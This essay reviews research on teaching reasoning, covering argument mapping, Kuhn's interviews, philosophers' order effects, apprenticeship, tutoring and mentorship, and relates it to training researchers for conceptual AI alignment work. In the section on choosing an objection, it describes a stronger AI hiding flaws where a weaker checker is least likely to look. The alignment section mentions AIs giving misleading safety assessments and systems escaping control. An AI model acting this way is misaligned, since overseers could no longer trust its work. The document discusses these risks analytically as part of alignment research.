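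In *The effects of argument mapping-infused critical thinking instruction on reflective judgement performance*, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2015) divided the students by their disposition to think critically. After learning to map arguments, students with a weak disposition improved but those with a strong disposition got worse, even though students with a strong disposition improved in the other two groups. Mapping might help people who don't usually examine arguments and hinder those who already do. But the 81 students were split into six subgroups, averaging about 13 each, so this pattern needs a larger trial before anyone relies on it. The untrained students were also mostly people who had wanted the course but had a timetable clash, so assignment to that group was not fully random.

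The students' reflective judgment scores correlated with their CCTST scores at .34 before the course and .43 after it. The two tests therefore measure related but different things, so a gain on the CCTST is weak evidence that students have become better at reasoning about questions that have no answer key.

### Kuhn's interviews about everyday causes

Before she developed her debate programme, Kuhn interviewed 160 people, from teenagers to people in their sixties, about why released prisoners return to crime, why children fail at school, and what causes unemployment. She asked each person for a cause and for evidence, then for another theory someone might hold, an objection, and a reply to that objection (Kuhn, 1993, *Science as Argument*).

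On average, about 40 percent of people gave what Kuhn called genuine evidence, meaning anything distinct from the theory that bears on whether it is true. The evidence didn't have to be convincing. One woman thought that prisoners reoffend because they are fed and looked after in prison, while people outside reject them. When the interviewer asked for evidence, she described the same sequence again in more detail. Kuhn calls this pseudoevidence because it makes the theory easier to imagine without giving a reason to prefer it to another. The woman could have given genuine evidence by saying, for example, that prisoners with a home and friends waiting for them reoffend less often.

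About 60 percent of participants could describe an alternative theory. Some of the others repeated their own theory, and one said that most people think the way he or she does. Failing to think of an alternative may explain why people see no need for evidence, since evidence matters most when there is another theory to rule out. Ricco notes that even five- and six-year-olds prefer reasons that add something to a claim over reasons that only repeat it. So adults who give pseudoevidence can probably tell the two apart, but may not notice that their own reason adds nothing.

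The results provide some evidence for a general skill in argument. If success on one topic were unrelated to success on the others, only about 6 percent of people would give genuine evidence on all three (0.4³ = 0.064), but 16 percent did. However, the difference could be due to general intelligence or education rather than a separate skill in argument.

*The Skills of Argument by Deanna Kuhn* (Baron, 1992), a review of the book that reports the interviews, gives more of the results. People with some college education and teenagers heading for college succeeded more often than others, typically by around 25 percentage points. Age and sex made almost no difference. People's confidence in their theories was unrelated to the quality of their evidence. Only 14 percent of the college group and 5 percent of the others held that people can compare views on their merits even when certainty is impossible,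 a view close to King and Kitchener's highest level.

Kuhn also interviewed five philosophy students who were writing their doctoral dissertations, and they succeeded on every question. In the interviews, she presented a study of 25 prisoners that had no comparison group and was useless for deciding between causes. Most people thought it supported their own theory. The philosophers were the only group whose members all pointed out this flaw, though Baron wonders what they would have said about useful evidence. Their perfect record on so many questions is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't show whether they learned these skills from philosophy or already had them when they chose the subject.

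Baron also thinks that Kuhn's scoring was sometimes too strict. She worded her questions as if everyone had a theory and was committed to it, so someone who sensibly had no opinion would have scored badly, though few people were in that position. He argues, too, that a mechanism can be evidence. For example, the claim that electromagnetic fields cause cancer is more credible if living tissue contains particles that respond to magnets.

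Kuhn answers that scientists have confirmed theories that once seemed implausible and refuted plausible ones. This shows only that plausibility isn't proof. A believable mechanism should raise confidence somewhat, provided the alternatives are less believable. The woman who thought prisoners miss being looked after had given a reason to take her theory seriously, but hadn't compared it with any other.

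### Experts and novices on a policy problem

The five teachers and five probation officers in Kuhn's sample did no better than other people on the topics they knew from work, but ten people are too few to rule out a difference. Her scoring recorded whether an answer had the right form, so a probation officer could know a great deal about prisoners without scoring higher.

*Problem-Solving Skill in the Social Sciences* (1983), by James Voss and colleagues, used a problem on which subject knowledge could make more difference. They asked people to imagine running the Soviet ministry of agriculture after several years of poor harvests, and to explain how they would increase production. The participants included political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, students taking a course on Soviet politics, and chemists.

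The specialists usually started by working out what kind of problem it was. They went over earlier reforms and the limits that climate and ideology would place on new ones, which took up about a quarter of their answers. Then they traced the poor harvests to a few underlying causes, proposed a broad remedy and argued for it at length. The students spent almost no time defining the problem. Most listed separate faults and suggested a fix for each, such as more fertiliser or better machinery, but gave little argument that the fixes would work. The chemists answered much like the students.

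The chemists were experienced researchers, so scientific training in another field wasn't enough. This fits John McPeck's view, because nobody can learn from a failed reform they have never heard of. But asking why earlier attempts failed before proposing a new one is useful in almost any field. A chemist with this habit and a week in a library might have given a much better answer, but the study didn't test this. Nobody tried the proposals either, so the study shows how specialists' answers differed from other people's, but not whether the specialists' plans would have increased wheat production.

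### Philosophers and the order of moral cases

Philosophers know the literature on moral dilemmas well and tend to score highly on the Cognitive Reflection Test. If training in argument protects people from irrelevant influences, it should protect philosophers when they judge familiar moral cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) presented such cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. The order affected all three groups' judgments about equally.

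Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, then gave expertise a better chance to help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 percent of whom had PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people unless someone acts:

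- In Switch, you can divert it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person.
- In Push, you can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it.
- In Drop, you can stop it by pulling a lever that drops a person onto the track.

Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two cases on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Switch received an average rating of 3.2 from those who saw it first and 4.2 from those who saw it after Push or Drop.

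This matters to philosophers because they use the contrast between such cases as evidence for the doctrine of double effect. The doctrine holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. A person who judges the two cases equally bad has less reason to accept it. These are the percentages who gave both cases the same rating:

| Group and cases | Switch first | Switch second |
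|---|---|---|
| Everyone, Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone, Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics, either pair | 26% | 56% |
| Other philosophers, either pair | 42% | 52% |

The effect of order was not significantly smaller for philosophers than for other academics, and the study was large enough to detect a fairly small difference. Ethicists seem to have been more affected than other philosophers, but there were only 99 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. Philosophers who called themselves experts on these cases, or who said they already had a stable opinion, were not less affected.

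Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half of the participants wait 15 seconds before answering each question, and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and imagine other versions of the case. These participants took about twice as long as the others, typically 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first case. They were less likely to rate the two cases the same, so reflection changed their answers, but it did not reduce the effect of the order in which the cases appeared.

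### The same numbers in different words

The second test described a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain. The other had a 1/4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3/4 chance of saving nobody, so it would also save 200 on average. Other participants saw the same kind of choice described in terms of deaths, so the safe programme meant 600 people would die.

Among philosophers, 32 percent chose the risky programme when the question was worded in terms of lives saved, and 79 percent did when it was worded in terms of deaths. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 percent. The wording therefore shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points and other academics' by 40. That difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that philosophers were less affected. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite research in which such wording affected intelligence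 analysts more than college students.

These answers might be defensible if the two wordings mean different things. David Mandel suggests that people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme better than the stated figure implies. Similarly, "600 will die" could mean at least 600. But then the wording should have had the same effect on the second problem people saw as on the first. Instead, their second answers shifted towards those of people who had seen the opposite wording first, as if to stay consistent with their own first answer.

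There is weaker evidence that the order of the cases also changes the principles philosophers accept. In the earlier study, 62 percent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect after seeing the cases in one order, and 46 percent did after seeing them in the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59 and 62 percent, a small difference in the opposite direction. So when order affects a philosopher's judgment about a case, it doesn't always affect their general views.

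### In defence of philosophers

Philosophers who trust their colleagues' judgments about such cases often appeal to the "expertise defence", the claim that training protects philosophers from the biases of ordinary people. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less likely to be influenced by irrelevant factors. In their experiments, philosophers' judgments depended on whether a case described them or someone else as acting. The effect was about as large as for non-philosophers but in the opposite direction, so philosophers' intuitions were different but no more reliable. Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, in *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011), found that personality was related to judgments about free will even among people with proven expertise on the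 subject.

Later work is slightly more favourable. In a study described in the Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. The ethicists showed some of these biases, but in some cases did slightly better than laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this advantage is too limited to support the expertise defence as philosophers usually state it.

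A different reply is that these experiments test the wrong skill. Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch argue that philosophers don't treat a gut reaction to a case as evidence. They give arguments for their verdicts, and colleagues challenge those arguments for years. A philosopher who answers a survey in 98 seconds does little of this. The reply is partly right, since no one has tested whether order effects persist after a year of seminars and written objections. But someone still has to judge whether an argument's premises are plausible. If that judgment depends on which case came first, even a careful argument can reach a wrong conclusion. Discussion would correct the error only if other people had seen the cases in a different order, or if someone thought to check for an order effect.

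Order might also be a legitimate influence, because reading Push first could help people notice that Switch, too, involves killing someone who was in no danger. If so, people who saw Switch first should have made the same connection when they reached Push, and either rated Push less harshly or regretted their first answer. They did rate Push a little less harshly, but this change was much smaller than the change in ratings of Switch. At most, this would explain why one order leads to better judgments, and philosophers would still need to know which order.

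### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein held opposite views of experts. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the signs an expert notices are reliably connected to what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well, because fires behave in regular ways and a commander soon sees whether a decision worked, but people who make long-term political forecasts don't. Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure when these conditions aren't met.

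Philosophical work consists of several tasks, and they meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Task | Regular environment | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises | Yes, since the same forms are valid in every subject | Often quick and clear, from a proof or counterexample |
| Finding an unstated premise or a word used in two senses | Mostly | Good with a teacher or critical colleagues |
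| Judging whether an act in an imagined case is wrong | Unknown, because nobody can check reactions against the truth | Only whether other people agree |
| Judging which of two rival theories is true | Unknown | Slow, disputed or absent |

The results fit this division. Kuhn's philosophy students excelled at finding evidence, objections and alternatives, and teachers and fellow students can correct mistakes in this work within minutes. The philosophers in the boxcar experiments were judging imagined cases, where experience doesn't correct mistakes this way. The fit is rough, because Kuhn's sample had only five philosophy students and the two studies tested different people.

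Agreement is a risky substitute for feedback on whether an answer is true. A student whose teachers favor one verdict will learn to give it, whether or not it is correct. She may then feel as sure of her judgment as a fire commander does, and her colleagues, who learned from the same teachers, will agree with her.

Consistency is easier to check than correctness. A teacher could give half a class Push first and the other half Switch first, then show everyone how much the order changed the average judgment. The students would not learn who was right, as forecasters in a tournament do, but they would get clear feedback on one source of error. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest trying feedback-based training, since expertise and brief reflection made no difference. An experiment could randomly assign philosophers to several rounds of this exercise, then test them months later on unfamiliar cases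 to see whether order affected them less.

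## Apprenticeship and tutorials: how tacit reasoning skill is passed on

Skill is tacit when people can use it but can't fully put it into words. Fire commanders, for example, often can't explain how they knew what to do. If good judgment of arguments is partly tacit, textbooks and lists of fallacies can't teach all of it, and trainees may need to work alongside someone who already has it, which is how universities train most researchers.

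### Choosing an objection

Suppose a trainee drafts this argument: "Checking an answer is easier than finding it. A weak AI system can therefore safely supervise a stronger one by checking its work." Colleagues raise three objections:

- Checking everything would take too long.
- Some answers are as hard to check as to find, such as a plan whose bad effects appear only years later.
- A stronger system that wanted to get bad work accepted could hide the flaws where the checker is least likely to look.

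All three objections are reasonable, but the trainee has time to pursue only one. He could answer the complaint about time by having the weak system check a random sample, which would leave his argument almost intact. The objection about slow-acting plans would limit his conclusion to certain tasks. The objection about hidden flaws threatens his conclusion even for tasks where checking is usually easy, because hidden flaws, unlike honest mistakes, fall where the checker is weakest. An experienced researcher might pick this last objection within a minute.

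A tutor could explain part of her choice of objection with a rule, such as "prefer objections that the author can't answer with a small change". But the trainee would still have to judge whether a small change would answer an objection, and the tutor may be able to tell only because she has seen many arguments repaired and many others fail. More rules would help, but the trainee would need judgment to apply those too.

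### A laser that nobody built from papers alone

The best-known evidence that written instructions can fall short comes from physics. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there.

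Secrecy explains some of this. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article shows that you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. If secrecy were the whole explanation, the missing knowledge would be withheld rather than tacit, and more complete papers would solve the problem.

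But attempts often failed even after open visits, because the builders themselves didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which another laboratory found impossible. An American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail instead, and these worked well. In another case, a laser worked only because of a property of its transformer that people had thought insignificant. A Canadian scientist spotted this because of his earlier experience.

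Once someone has noticed such a detail, they can write it down, so some of this knowledge had just not been put into words yet. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers. One American group planned to follow it, but first phoned its authors to check the measurements. Collins wrote before that group had finished, so his study doesn't show that complete instructions would have failed.

He thought the lesson applied to theoretical science too, because even algebra depends on unstated rules, such as the rule that x means the same in chalk as in print. This is plausible, but his interviews didn't test it. The physicists could also check their skill by seeing whether their laser worked, but a trainee has no such test for his judgment of which objections are worth raising.

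### Six methods, applied to a draft

In *Cognitive Apprenticeship* (1987), Collins, Brown and Newman proposed teaching thinking the way craftsmen teach a trade. The report, which became a much-cited book chapter in 1989, draws on the anthropologist Jean Lave's account of a tailor's shop in West Africa. Apprentices there watch the tailors, then sew with help, and get less help as they improve. Students can't watch a teacher think the way apprentices watch a tailor cut a sleeve, so both teacher and student have to do some of their thinking aloud.

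The proposal has six methods. A supervisor could apply them to the draft about checking like this:

1. Modelling: The supervisor reads the draft for the first time in front of the trainee and says what she is thinking, including which objections she drops and why.
2. Coaching: The trainee looks for objections himself while she watches and comments. If he spends ten minutes on the cost of checking, she asks how much of the argument would survive if he were right.
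3. Scaffolding: She does the parts he can't manage yet. At first she supplies the three objections and he only ranks them. Later he has to find them too. The gradual withdrawal of help is called fading.
4. Articulation: He explains why he ranked the hidden flaws first. She may also ask him to criticise a colleague's draft, which makes him state his standards.
5. Reflection: They each rank the objections to a new draft separately, then go back over their reasoning to find where they diverged.
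6. Exploration: He picks a question of his own, drafts an argument and decides what to pursue.

Modelling works best on a problem the expert hasn't already solved. The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld invited students to bring hard problems to class and sometimes got stuck in front of them. Textbooks usually show only the method that worked, and research papers seldom mention objections that their authors considered at length and then dropped.

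Collins and colleagues accept that experts may never be able to put all their strategies into words, which is one reason they want students to watch experts as well as listen to them. They also note that apprentices often learn from several masters and so discover that experts work in different ways. Having several teachers matters more for learning to argue than for learning tailoring, because a trainee with only one supervisor may just learn to agree with her.

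### Reciprocal teaching of reading

The report describes three teaching programmes as "success models", chosen because they had worked, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it. One taught writing with cue cards and led children to revise their ideas ten times as often. Researchers have since tested another, reciprocal teaching, far more than the other two.

Annemarie Palincsar and Ann Brown designed reciprocal teaching for children who could read words aloud but didn't understand the text. The teacher and pupils silently read a paragraph. Then one of them asks a question about it, summarises it, clears up anything confusing and predicts what comes next. The teacher leads first, and then pupils take turns leading, with as much help as they need.

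In a pilot study of reciprocal teaching, pupils' scores on comprehension questions rose from 15 to 85 percent after about 20 sessions, and were still at 60 percent six months later. Palincsar and Brown then compared six seventh graders taught this way with three other groups of six. Five of the six reached 70 to 80 percent, about as high as average readers. The other groups hardly improved, even one that had practised finding answers in the text. The trained pupils also improved from about 20 to 60 percent on tests in their ordinary science and social studies lessons, where nobody told them the tests were part of the study. This is encouraging evidence that the training transfers to a new setting, but it comes from six children whom Palincsar taught herself.

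Larger studies and more independent tests found much smaller effects. Rosenshine and Meister (1994) reviewed 16 studies and separated tests that the experimenters had written from standardized ones. England has since run two large randomized trials of a version for small groups of 9- to 11-year-olds, which Torres Blas, Forsyth and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal Reading effectiveness trial*, report:

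| Evidence | Test | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenshine and Meister's review | Written by the experimenters | 0.88 (median) |
| Rosenshine and Meister's review | Standardized | 0.32 (median) |
| English trial, 98 schools | Standardized | 0.14 |
| English trial, 295 schools | Standardized | 0.06 |

If the programme did nothing, a difference as large as the one in the 295-school trial would still arise by chance about 12 percent of the time. There was also no sign of improvement in understanding whole passages, the programme's main aim. The Education Endowment Foundation's *FFT Reciprocal Reading*, a summary by the charity that paid for both trials, counts the result as a month's extra progress and expresses more confidence that the programme caused it than the evidence supports.

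Some of the comparison schools used other reading programmes, which may have hidden part of the benefit. Pupils who had at least 20 sessions within 12 weeks seemed to gain more, though the schools that managed this may have been better organised. An American government review, What Works Clearinghouse's *Reciprocal Teaching* (2010), also found mixed results among adolescents. The average gain was 6 percentile points (an effect size of about 0.15), but results ranged from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 42.

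A method can therefore work very well when its inventors teach a few pupils and do little when hundreds of schools adopt it. The small gains are a reason not to rely on the early results when planning a programme. They don't show that apprenticeship fails, because a teacher with two days' training and six pupils may not provide much apprenticeship.

### Schoenfeld's problem-solving course

Schoenfeld's students were closer to trainee researchers. He taught undergraduates general strategies for hard mathematics problems, based on those of the mathematician George Pólya. One is to try small cases and look for a pattern. For example, to add up

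1/(1 × 2) + 1/(2 × 3) + … + 1/(n × (n + 1))

a student can work out the total after one, two, three and four terms. The results are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5, which suggests that the answer is n/(n + 1). The student then has to prove it.

Students also needed to learn when to use a strategy. After introducing one, Schoenfeld spent a week setting problems, only about a third of which it helped to solve, and he returned to it occasionally for the rest of the course. While students worked in small groups, he went round asking what they were doing, why, and how it would help them solve the problem. In time they began to ask themselves these questions. A trainee could ask the same questions when deciding which objection to pursue.

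*Explicit Heuristic Training as a Variable in Problem-Solving Performance* (Schoenfeld, 1979) reports a laboratory experiment on whether students need to hear problem-solving strategies named. Seven science and mathematics students worked on the same 20 practice problems over two weeks and saw the same solutions. Four, chosen at random, also learned five strategies and saw notes marking where each solution used one.

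| Group | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies named (4 students) | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Same solutions, strategies not named (3 students) | 5 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Each of the four gained more than any of the other three. If naming the strategies made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 35, so the result is probably not luck, despite the tiny sample. It suggests that people don't always pick up an expert's strategies just by studying finished solutions. Seeing many good papers may likewise not be enough to teach someone how to choose objections.

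However, the four students had the list of strategies in front of them during the final test, and the experimenter reminded them every five minutes to look at it. As with the hint in the radiation experiments, they might not have thought of the strategies on their own.

In 1982 Schoenfeld tested the full course by comparing 11 students who took it as an intensive month-long class with 8 who took a programming course. His students improved more at solving problems. They also became more likely to group problems by the mathematics needed to solve them than by surface features such as triangles. People who see problems this way are more likely to notice when an old method fits a new case. But the groups were small, and the students had chosen their courses.

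### How much one-to-one teaching helps

Apprenticeship usually involves individual attention, which many people believe is extraordinarily effective. That belief owes a lot to the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom, who reported in 1984 that the average student with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations above the average for an ordinary class, higher than about 98 percent of the students in that class.

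Bloom's figure came mainly from experiments by two of his doctoral students, in which schoolchildren spent about three weeks on a unit in probability or map-making. The tutored children had to master each part before moving on, but those in the ordinary class did not. A third group was taught as a class and also had to master each part, but with a lower pass mark than the tutored group. The result therefore combines the effects of having a tutor and of a stricter standard. The tests also covered exactly what the unit had taught.

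Later estimates are much lower. In a 2011 review, mostly of science and mathematics teaching, Kurt VanLehn found an average effect of 0.79 for human tutors compared with no tutoring. Software that gave feedback on each step of a solution did almost as well, at 0.76. This suggests that tutors help largely by catching mistakes as they happen, which is easier in algebra than in an argument where people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

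In 2020 Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 randomized trials of tutoring for schoolchildren and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 64th percentile. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken later analysed 265 trials. In those that most resembled a large American programme and measured results with standardized tests, the effects were a third to a half as large as the average across all 265.

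Tutoring is therefore one of the better-supported ways to teach school subjects, but its effect is far smaller than Bloom's figure. Most of the pupils in these trials were learning to read or do mathematics, and their tutors knew the answers, so the trials provide little evidence about whether a tutor can pass on judgment about open questions.

### Oxford-style tutorials

For a typical weekly tutorial at Oxford or Cambridge, one to three students each write an essay, then spend an hour defending their work to a tutor who looks for weak points. If a philosophy student argues that promises bind us only because breaking them does harm, the tutor may ask what is wrong with breaking a promise to someone who has died. The objection is chosen for her argument, she has to answer it on the spot, and she sees which of her claims the tutor thought worth attacking.

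Many former students say that tutorials taught them to think, but there is little direct evidence that tutorials do this. No published trial seems to have randomly assigned students to tutorials or another form of teaching and then compared their reasoning. Oxford graduates' success doesn't show that tutorials work, because Oxford chooses applicants who already reason well. The Princeton mapping seminar offers indirect support, since its students also got detailed criticism of their work in small classes. However, they practised for far more than an hour a week.

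Most research on tutorials is based on students' reports of their experience. In interviews Paul Ashwin published in 2005, some Oxford students thought a tutorial was for having the tutor explain what they hadn't understood. Others saw it as an exchange in which both sides might come to see the subject differently. The first group may get a private lesson rather than practice in argument. A programme that copies the format would have to make sure trainees do most of the arguing.

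### Doctoral students who lost their professors

Doctoral training is the longest apprenticeship in reasoning that most researchers go through. Comparing the students of famous and obscure supervisors doesn't reliably show its effect, because famous supervisors can choose the best applicants. Fabian Waldinger avoided this problem in a 2010 study of mathematics in Nazi Germany. From 1933 the government dismissed about 18 percent of mathematics professors because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome. Some departments lost more than half of their professors, while others lost none.

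Waldinger compared how students' later careers changed in departments that lost eminent professors and in those that didn't. The students had already started their doctorates when the professors left, so they couldn't have chosen their university with the losses in mind. A fall of one standard deviation in the quality of a department's professors, measured by citations of their work, lowered a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by about 13 percentage points and the chance of ever becoming a full professor by about 10 points.

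This is strong evidence that good professors help their students' careers, but weaker evidence that they improve their students' reasoning. A student whose professor had to flee lost a teacher, but also someone who could suggest a promising topic, write recommendations and introduce him to other mathematicians. Publication is better evidence of reasoning than a professorship, because editors of mathematics journals look for correct and interesting proofs, whereas getting a professorship depends more on reputation and contacts. But even a student who publishes a proof may have succeeded more because his professor chose a good problem than because he learned to think better.

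In 2020 Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi tried to isolate what mentors pass on, using records of nearly 40,000 scientists. They compared the students of mentors who would later win a major prize with similar students of mentors who had equally good records at the time but never won such a prize. Students of the future winners were two to four times as likely to reach the top of their field, for example by winning prizes. These students did best when they worked on their own topics and wrote few papers with their mentor.

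Ma and colleagues think that the future prizewinners taught their students an unwritten skill for doing outstanding research. This fits the success of students who chose their own topics, which is hard to attribute to inheriting a good one. But the most able students may also be the most independent. Matching students on their records can't rule out that future prizewinners were better at spotting talent, or that students with good judgment recognised which mentors were doing the best work. Prize committees also rely on nominations, and a mentor who has won can nominate former students. The study of the German dismissals deals with selection much better, but neither study tested how well anyone judged an argument.

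## How close the studied skills are to conceptual alignment work

None of the training studies tested people on conceptual alignment work, so how far their results apply to it depends on how closely the skills they measured resemble what researchers in the field do.

Conceptual work has no answer key, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that people's judgment of such work is systematically flawed. Even experimental research involves some conceptual work. For example, researchers can't safely put a very powerful AI system in a position to do serious harm to see what happens. They have to test something else, such as whether the system answers questions honestly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers must then judge how relevant the result is.

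That judgment can involve tasks such as clarifying a concept, reconstructing an argument, finding a hidden premise, building a counterexample, weighing considerations, and choosing which question to work on.

### Six tasks in one argument

An argument in Carlsmith's essay on automating alignment research is short enough to take through all six. He compares two ways of building an aligned superintelligence, an AI system that is far more capable than people and does what they intend. People could do all the research themselves. Or they could first build an "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product"), meaning AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts, and let it help with the rest. His argument for concentrating on the second path runs roughly like this:

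1. Building an alignment MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence.
2. So if people can build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they can build an alignment MVP.
3. If they can build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they can also do it with an MVP's help.
4. So the MVP path can succeed whenever the humans-only path can.
5. The MVP path might also succeed where the humans-only path can't.
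6. So the MVP path is the better one to focus on.

Reconstructing the argument shows that its last step moves from what is possible to what is worth trying. Carlsmith supports this step further by saying he thinks an MVP would be much easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, so this path would be faster and more likely to succeed with the same resources. He allows that people could dispute this.

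Clarifying what "alignment MVP" means shows when premise 1 needs an argument. An aligned superintelligence could do alignment research at least as well as top experts, so it would count as an MVP, and premise 1 is true by definition. But an MVP is useful as a stepping stone only if it is weaker than a superintelligence, and then premise 1 needs an argument. Carlsmith also distinguishes an MVP from a "hand-off", after which people play no meaningful part in making sure the research is sound and safe. People could still supervise an MVP, so a reader who confused the two might wrongly accuse him of leaving everything to AI.

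One hidden premise is that people could tell a real MVP from a system whose research only looked good. Carlsmith recognizes this and spends much of the essay on how people could check research done by AI.

A reader could test the last step by looking for a case where the MVP path can succeed but is still the worse choice. For example, researchers might be able to solve the problem unaided in thirty years, or to build an MVP in five, but only by first building systems that might escape their control. The humans-only path would then be safer, provided nobody else built dangerous AI during those thirty years.

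Carlsmith doubts that the world would hold back for long, and fears that slow, scarce human researchers would run out of time. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about relying on AIs to do the research, arguing that they could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even without trying to deceive anyone. No experiment can settle how much weight each worry deserves before someone has to choose between human researchers and AIs.

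Carlsmith's argument also began with a choice of question. He used to think about how hard the alignment problem would be for people working alone, and now thinks this was the wrong question. If he is right, someone could have reasoned flawlessly about the old question for years without much benefit.

### The nearest measure of each task

The table gives a judgment of how much each task differs from the closest measure used in the training studies. "Feedback" means whether anyone can mark an answer right or wrong. "Time" means how long after the lessons people took the test, which matters because researchers would need the skill for years.

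| Task | Nearest measure | Subject | Difficulty | Feedback | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify a concept | **Not measured** | | | | |
| Reconstruct an argument | Essays by Princeton seminar students | Near: philosophy | Near: academic texts | Fairly near: markers can compare the essay with the text | Far: during the course |
| Find a hidden premise | LSAT Logical Reasoning | Far: mostly general topics | Far: a few sentences, with answers to choose from | Far: answer key | Far: end of the course |
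| Build a counterexample | **Not measured**; closest is Wason's card task | Far: letters and numbers | Far: all the cards are in view | Far: one right answer | Far: end of the course |
| Weigh considerations | Reflective judgment in the Galway trial | Fairly far: everyday problems | Fairly far: short questions | Near: no answer key | Fairly near: up to six months later |
| Choose a question | **Not measured** | | | | |

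The evidence for gains tends to be weakest on the measures closest to conceptual alignment work. The Princeton seminar's gain of about 0.4 to 0.5 on LSAT questions is one of the better results for any course. But LSAT questions often include hints about what to look for, while a reader of Carlsmith's essay has to notice without a prompt that the argument assumes people can recognise an MVP. The evidence from the seminar's essays is much weaker. The Galway courses made no clear difference to reflective judgment, which also lacks an answer key.

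Wason's task partly resembles conceptual alignment work, because people must look for a case that would break a rule. But a logic course hardly improved performance on it, and inventing a case, as alignment work requires, is probably harder than choosing from four. Kuhn's debate programme led many more pupils to criticise an opposing view in their essays, but any criticism counted, whether or not an expert would take it seriously.

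The forecasting tournaments may also measure how well people weigh considerations, since forecasters had to balance conflicting evidence. But forecasters learned the outcomes, so their feedback was very different from what people get in conceptual work.

### Tests for the missing tasks

Researchers have started to build tests of some of these tasks for AI systems rather than people. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), one language model defines a concept such as "friend", another looks for a counterexample, and another repairs the definition. Five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid. Trainees could play the same game with "goal" or "deception", two concepts that cause problems in alignment, and experts could judge how many of their counterexamples are valid.

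Weighing considerations is harder to mark, but a programme can check whether a person's judgments fit together. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to language models. For example, a model is inconsistent if it gives a claim a probability of 30 percent but gives a probability of 40 percent that this claim and a second one are both true. A programme could ask trainees for the two probabilities a week apart. Like changing the order of the boxcar cases, this would test whether trainees' judgments are consistent, but not whether they are correct.

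Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a benchmark called TASTE for the skill of choosing research questions. It uses 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with the benchmark's preferences 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. All the proposals are for empirical research, so agreement on conceptual questions might be lower. Agreement with today's researchers is also a risky goal for trainees, because most researchers may overlook a good new question.

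### Selecting people or training them

People who apply to become alignment researchers probably reason better than most of the people in these studies, so they have less room to improve on tests like the CCTST. They may also already have the habits that a course teaches. In Boston, the strongest readers gained less than half as much from debate as the weakest. But Princeton's first-year students were strong reasoners too, and they improved a good deal with enough practice and detailed feedback.

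Choosing people carefully may do more. If scores on a selection test follow a bell curve, the people a programme accepts will outperform the average applicant by

advantage = r × average test score of those accepted

where r is the correlation between the test and later performance, and the test score is in standard deviations above the average applicant. If a programme accepts the best tenth of its applicants, their average score will be about 1.75. With a correlation of .5, they will go on to perform 0.88 standard deviations better than the average applicant. Even with a correlation of .2, the advantage is 0.35, as large as the effect of a typical critical thinking course. When half the applicants get in, the average score is only 0.8, and the advantage at a correlation of .2 falls to 0.16.

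Nobody knows how strongly selection scores correlate with the quality of applicants' later conceptual alignment work. Finding out would require following applicants for years and judging their research, and the judges might favour people who agree with them. If several programmes compete for the same ten brilliant applicants, better selection changes where those people work but, unlike training, can't increase the number of good researchers.

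The opposing case is that a small average gain can greatly increase the number of highly skilled people. Suppose skill follows a bell curve, and only people at least two standard deviations above average, about 2.3 percent, do conceptual work of real value. If training raised everyone by 0.3 standard deviations, that threshold would be only 1.7 above the new average, and 4.5 percent of people would reach it, nearly twice as many as before.

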